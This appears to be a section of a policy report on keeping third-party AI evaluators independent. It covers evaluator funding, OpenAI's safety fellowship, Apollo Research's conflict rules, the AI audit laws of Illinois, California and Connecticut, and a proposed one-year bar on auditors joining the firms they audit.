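OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship in April 2026. Aivensa's *OpenAI starts a Safety Fellowship to seed independent alignment work* (2026) describes it as a pilot to support independent researchers and develop new talent. The fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI launches safety fellowship and strengthens child protection measures*. Fellows receive a stipend, computing power and a mentor, and OpenAI expects them to produce work such as a paper or dataset.

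If the fellows publish this work, other researchers can use it whether or not OpenAI likes the conclusions. Without the fellowship, a student whose university can't afford the computing power might have to settle for a smaller project or none. But OpenAI chooses the fellows, and connections may help. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants get into the company's access programmes.

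A fellowship also lets the developer see how someone works for several months before deciding whether to offer her a job. Miserocchi and colleagues found that a single conference paper makes a move to a top company more likely, and a fellow may finish with a paper and a mentor who can recommend her. The prospect of a job could encourage a fellow to work carefully, as it did Moody's analysts, but it also gives her a reason to avoid a project that would embarrass the company.

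OpenAI could show how much the fellowship adds to outside research by publishing where fellows work a year after it ends. If most return to universities or join nonprofits, the programme will have trained people who can check OpenAI's claims. If most join OpenAI or its competitors, their papers will remain public, but universities will have to train their replacements.

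## Audit laws and payment rules meant to keep evaluators independent

Developers often choose and pay the evaluators who test their models, as OpenAI does with the researchers in its fellowship. Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on outside audits of AI in 2026. Illinois went furthest by requiring yearly audits of the largest developers, but it lets each developer choose and pay its auditor.

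### Donations, government money and fees

Kalkar and colleagues compare today's market for AI evaluation with the market for credit ratings before 2008. A bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could take them to another, so strict agencies lost business. AI developers can shop around for evaluators in the same way.

Donations, METR's main source of income, remove this pressure because a developer can't cut them off after a harsh report. But donors can change their priorities, and the developer still decides what the evaluator may see. An evaluator funded by the government is also protected from losing fees, but it is exposed to budget cuts and changes of government. Kalkar and colleagues add that government bodies may have to cap salaries, which makes it harder to hire people developers also want.

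Apollo Research, which has a team working inside OpenAI, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks the companies it works for to pay market rates, at least until the field develops a better system. It has four rules to limit the resulting conflicts:

1. It turns down work if the pay depends on the outcome.
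2. It accepts no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
3. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.
4. It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

Fees make Apollo less dependent on a few foundations, and the first rule stops a client from paying extra for a favorable report. But the rules do not address repeat business. If one of an evaluator's five equally large clients leaves after a harsh report, the evaluator loses 20% of its income, while the client only has to find another evaluator.

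### Apollo's investors and Accenture's other business

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. None of the investors it named is a frontier developer. It also set up a separate team to sell safety software, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents.

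Apollo's monitoring software creates a conflict of interest. Apollo planned to sell it first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, which could include developers it evaluates. Apollo might then have to judge a developer's monitoring when part of it was Apollo's own product. Apollo's published rules do not clearly cover such sales, which are neither grants nor investments.

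The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, partly because those services could be worth more than the audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling the companies they evaluate advice or help with fixing problems.

Apollo relies partly on its board to protect its mission. It has reserved two seats for "mission directors", who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first, on a board of three. The second will exist only when the board grows to six, so mission directors will hold at most a third of the seats. Donations still support Apollo's governance and some of its research.

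Accenture, a large consultancy, began working with Anthropic on evaluation in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues cite this partnership as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. Because of Accenture's size, losing one evaluation contract would matter much less to it than to a small evaluator. However, Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a good relationship with a leading developer could be worth far more to it than the evaluations. A ban on selling other services would therefore affect Accenture more than a small evaluator that sells nothing else.

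### A shared fund that assigns the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. In one of their examples, an education company that builds a tutoring program on a frontier model would pay a fee based partly on how complex its evaluations were likely to be.

Evaluators qualified to test AI in education would bid by submitting plans that state what they would test and what evidence they would need. A committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several evaluators were suitable, it could rotate the work among them. The AI company could object that the chosen evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

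The fund would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed steps, such as collecting the data and delivering the report. The pay would be the same whether the tutor passed or failed, with no bonus for finding more faults. An evaluator that wrote a harsh report on one company could still get its next job from the committee. The body that licenses evaluators would check a sample of their reports, so the quality of an evaluator's work would affect its chances of getting more jobs.

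Under the proposal, if a company refused to hand over records, an arbitrator would decide whether it had to. An evaluator who still lacked the necessary evidence could report that as the result, so the company could not pass by withholding information.

The public would learn less than the licensing body, receiving only a short statement of what the evaluator had tested, the overall result and its limitations, along with combined findings from many evaluations. A university researcher who doubted a particular result would therefore have to trust the people who had seen the full report.

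Companies already fund several oversight bodies. American public companies pay compulsory fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their auditors' work. Drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their products. Meta voluntarily funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta can't take back the $130 million it initially put into a trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

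A pooled fund would protect evaluators from the companies that pay, but would make them depend on whoever ran it. Kalkar and colleagues would place the fund inside the licensing body, under separate management. Industry or a hostile government that gained control of that body could influence both who may evaluate and who gets the work. The plan also requires legislation and several institutions that do not yet exist.

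### Illinois: a compulsory audit that the developer buys

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would be exempt.

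From 2028, these companies must hire a third party every year to audit whether they meet the act's requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the act's most significant difference from California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a model or a consultancy's other contracts with the developer would count. The audit provisions set no waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, but the auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

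The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the act. METR has no such right at Anthropic. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. These precautions protect secrets, but they could make it harder for the auditor to defend a disputed finding later.

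Much of the audit checks whether the developer has followed a safety framework it wrote itself. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the company defines dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The act does not set how strict the company's thresholds must be. For example, one developer might promise to delay any model that can break into a poorly defended office network, while another promises to delay only models that can break into a well-defended bank. If both released a model that could break into the office but not the bank, only the first developer would fail its audit.

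The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so it can't quietly drop an audit after seeing bad results, as a company could have done in METR's pilot. The developer may redact material only for specific reasons, including trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as it safely can. The trade secrets exception could still cover much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted report.

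A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's model releases, so a company could release several models between audits:

12 ÷ 2 = 6

Brundage and colleagues recommend regular full reviews of matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. A major release or serious incident would trigger another review, and automated monitoring would cover faster changes. Findings would expire once the assumptions behind them no longer held.

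They also propose a four-level rating of how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which is not yet feasible. The Illinois act requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but not to rate their audits this way. Readers would have to work out from the redacted report how much the auditor had relied on the company's word.

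### California: licensed evaluators and registered auditors

Two related California laws took their final form on September 9, 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, but no company has to hire one.

A company that hires an independent verification organization (IVO) chooses which one and may pay market rates, but can't tie the payment to the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO's operations and management are independent of the company. The law has no specific rule on staff moves, but the agency must write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, and these must take into account conflicts that impair independence.

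A company might hire an IVO voluntarily because an audit could help it in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier draft that gave civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a designated private organisation had certified. This would have made a favourable result much more valuable and given developers a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law weakens that incentive, but also gives developers less reason to accept an audit.

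The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct or sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law does not assign auditors to companies. It allows reasonable fees but forbids other financial, business or employment ties that are likely to impair an auditor's independence. Auditors may not review systems they helped design or run.

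Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 has specific rules on job changes. A person may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An auditor also may not assign anyone to the audit who had significant responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

If these rules had covered METR's November assessment, the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the project. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, so he would have had to wait until late August 2027 to audit work he had been responsible for there. But the assessment was voluntary, so it probably would not have counted as an audit for complying with state law even if AB 1405 had been in force.

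Licensed accountants can satisfy the law by following their profession's standards. This way, they don't have to follow two sets of rules, but people doing the same AI audit may therefore face different limits on changing jobs.

The register will help people identify auditors more than it will help them find out whom those auditors depend on. It must include auditors' certifications, the standards they apply and a description of their services, but AB 1405 does not require them to list their clients, funders or staff's former employers. SB 813 comes closer by requiring IVOs to report changes in funding that bear on their independence. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, which would let outsiders look for conflicts of interest without assembling the information themselves.

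### Connecticut, Congress and the European Union

A Connecticut law lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) and provides for an evaluation with recommendations. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes and companies decide whether to take part.

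Kalkar and colleagues note that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to want a favourable result, as in California. The programme's evaluators could help other states by recording how often each IVO gives favourable results and whether companies prefer the IVOs that give them most often.

In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois by requiring assessments of the largest developers twice a year. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an IVO as a licensed organisation, so a developer could not meet the requirement by hiring an unlicensed firm. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Commerce Department would oversee the licensing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on July 23, 2026, and still pending in two House committees.

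An earlier federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Evaluators could have reported bad news with less fear that a developer would sue. But people harmed after a careless evaluation would also have had trouble suing the evaluator. An evaluator whose fee is safe and who is unlikely to be sued for carelessness needs another reason to be careful, such as the threat of losing its licence.

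Under a bill in Ohio, the state's attorney general could revoke an IVO's licence for outdated methods as well as for conflicts of interest. To enforce this, someone at the attorney general's office would need to know enough about AI testing to recognise when methods are outdated.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have models that pose systemic risks tested by qualified independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves. They may skip this if the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator.

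Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to such models after release, including versions with few safeguards.

### A one-year bar on joining an audited company

An early version of AB 1405 had a stricter rule on job changes. The text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Legislators removed this rule from the final law, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the company right after finishing the audit.

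Finance provides little evidence on whether such bars reduce bias, but a rough example shows how one might limit who can audit. Suppose 300 people are qualified to audit five frontier developers, and 30 of them take jobs at these developers each year. Under the draft rule, an evaluator who hoped to join OpenAI would have to stop auditing it at least a year before she moved, but she could still audit Google.

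The bar could do a lot of good because it would keep the evaluator off OpenAI's audits in the last year before her move, which is when the finance studies found favouritism. She could still impress OpenAI with good work elsewhere. The bar would be less useful if OpenAI secretly promised her a job before her last audit of the company.

If OpenAI would pay an evaluator $200,000 a year more than her present employer, a one-year bar on joining OpenAI would cost her $200,000. Over four years as an evaluator, that is equivalent to a pay cut of $50,000 a year. Someone choosing her first job might go straight to OpenAI instead of becoming an evaluator.

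The bar might also cause an evaluator trouble at work, because asking to stop auditing a company would reveal that she was thinking of joining it. An embedded evaluator would have to leave her placement.

If the bar deterred 15 people from entering the field, it would reduce the number of evaluators by 5%:

15 ÷ 300 = 5%

No one knows how many people it would really deter, but money could reduce the number. If all 30 leavers had to wait a full year, the cost of making up their lost pay would be:

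30 × $200,000 = $6 million a year

The field can afford that, since METR alone recently raised about $71 million in commitments. A pooled fund could pay the compensation so that the evaluator would not need to ask the developer for it. On these assumptions, a ban limited to companies the evaluator had recently audited seems worthwhile with compensation and riskier without it.

The rule that keeps former employees from auditing their old work is much less restrictive. They can evaluate other companies immediately, and whoever audits their old work can still ask them which records to look for. But a year's wait does not remove every financial tie, because people who leave a developer often keep their shares. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from the AI Evaluator Forum that would bar people from evaluating a company for as long as they or their immediate family own shares in it.

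### Established evaluators and everyday harms

Rules meant to exclude bad evaluators can also exclude new ones. Illinois requires auditors to have employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety, which few organisations have done. Connecticut will approve at most five evaluators. In California, the working groups on standards for independent verification organisations must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge will be useful, but they may favour criteria that suit evaluators their companies already use.

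Evaluators also have an interest in the rules. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and those organizations could gain work or influence if more governments required audits. However, in the paper Brundage and colleagues propose a check on auditors, a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke their accreditation.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that their proposed fund set aside money for training and new entrants, and that small evaluators face simpler paperwork. Each licence would cover a particular kind of work, so a firm that knows how children use AI tutors could qualify to test those tutors without also having to show that it could assess cyberattacks.

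Kalkar and colleagues object mainly to which harms the current laws cover. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected 100,000 disabled applicants would probably fall outside this definition. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with similar thresholds, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk.

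Evaluators of everyday systems also need access, and the organisation using a system may be unable to provide it. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its benefits software. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency did not provide complete data on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose requiring AI developers to share information with evaluators of products built on their models.

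It makes sense to start with catastrophic risks because few companies build frontier models. A small number of experts could audit them all, whereas businesses use AI in too many ways for that. A catastrophe is also irreversible, unlike an unfair hiring tool, which a company can change after people complain. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many AI systems need no outside evaluation. They think a model may need one if it screens job applicants but may not if a company uses it only to draft emails.

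Brundage and colleagues want compulsory audits of frontier developers to cover not only catastrophes but also ordinary errors that harm users, the theft of user data, and social problems such as addiction to AI. Illinois could move toward this by requiring the framework that each developer must write to address these harms, because auditors already have to check whether the developer complies with its framework.
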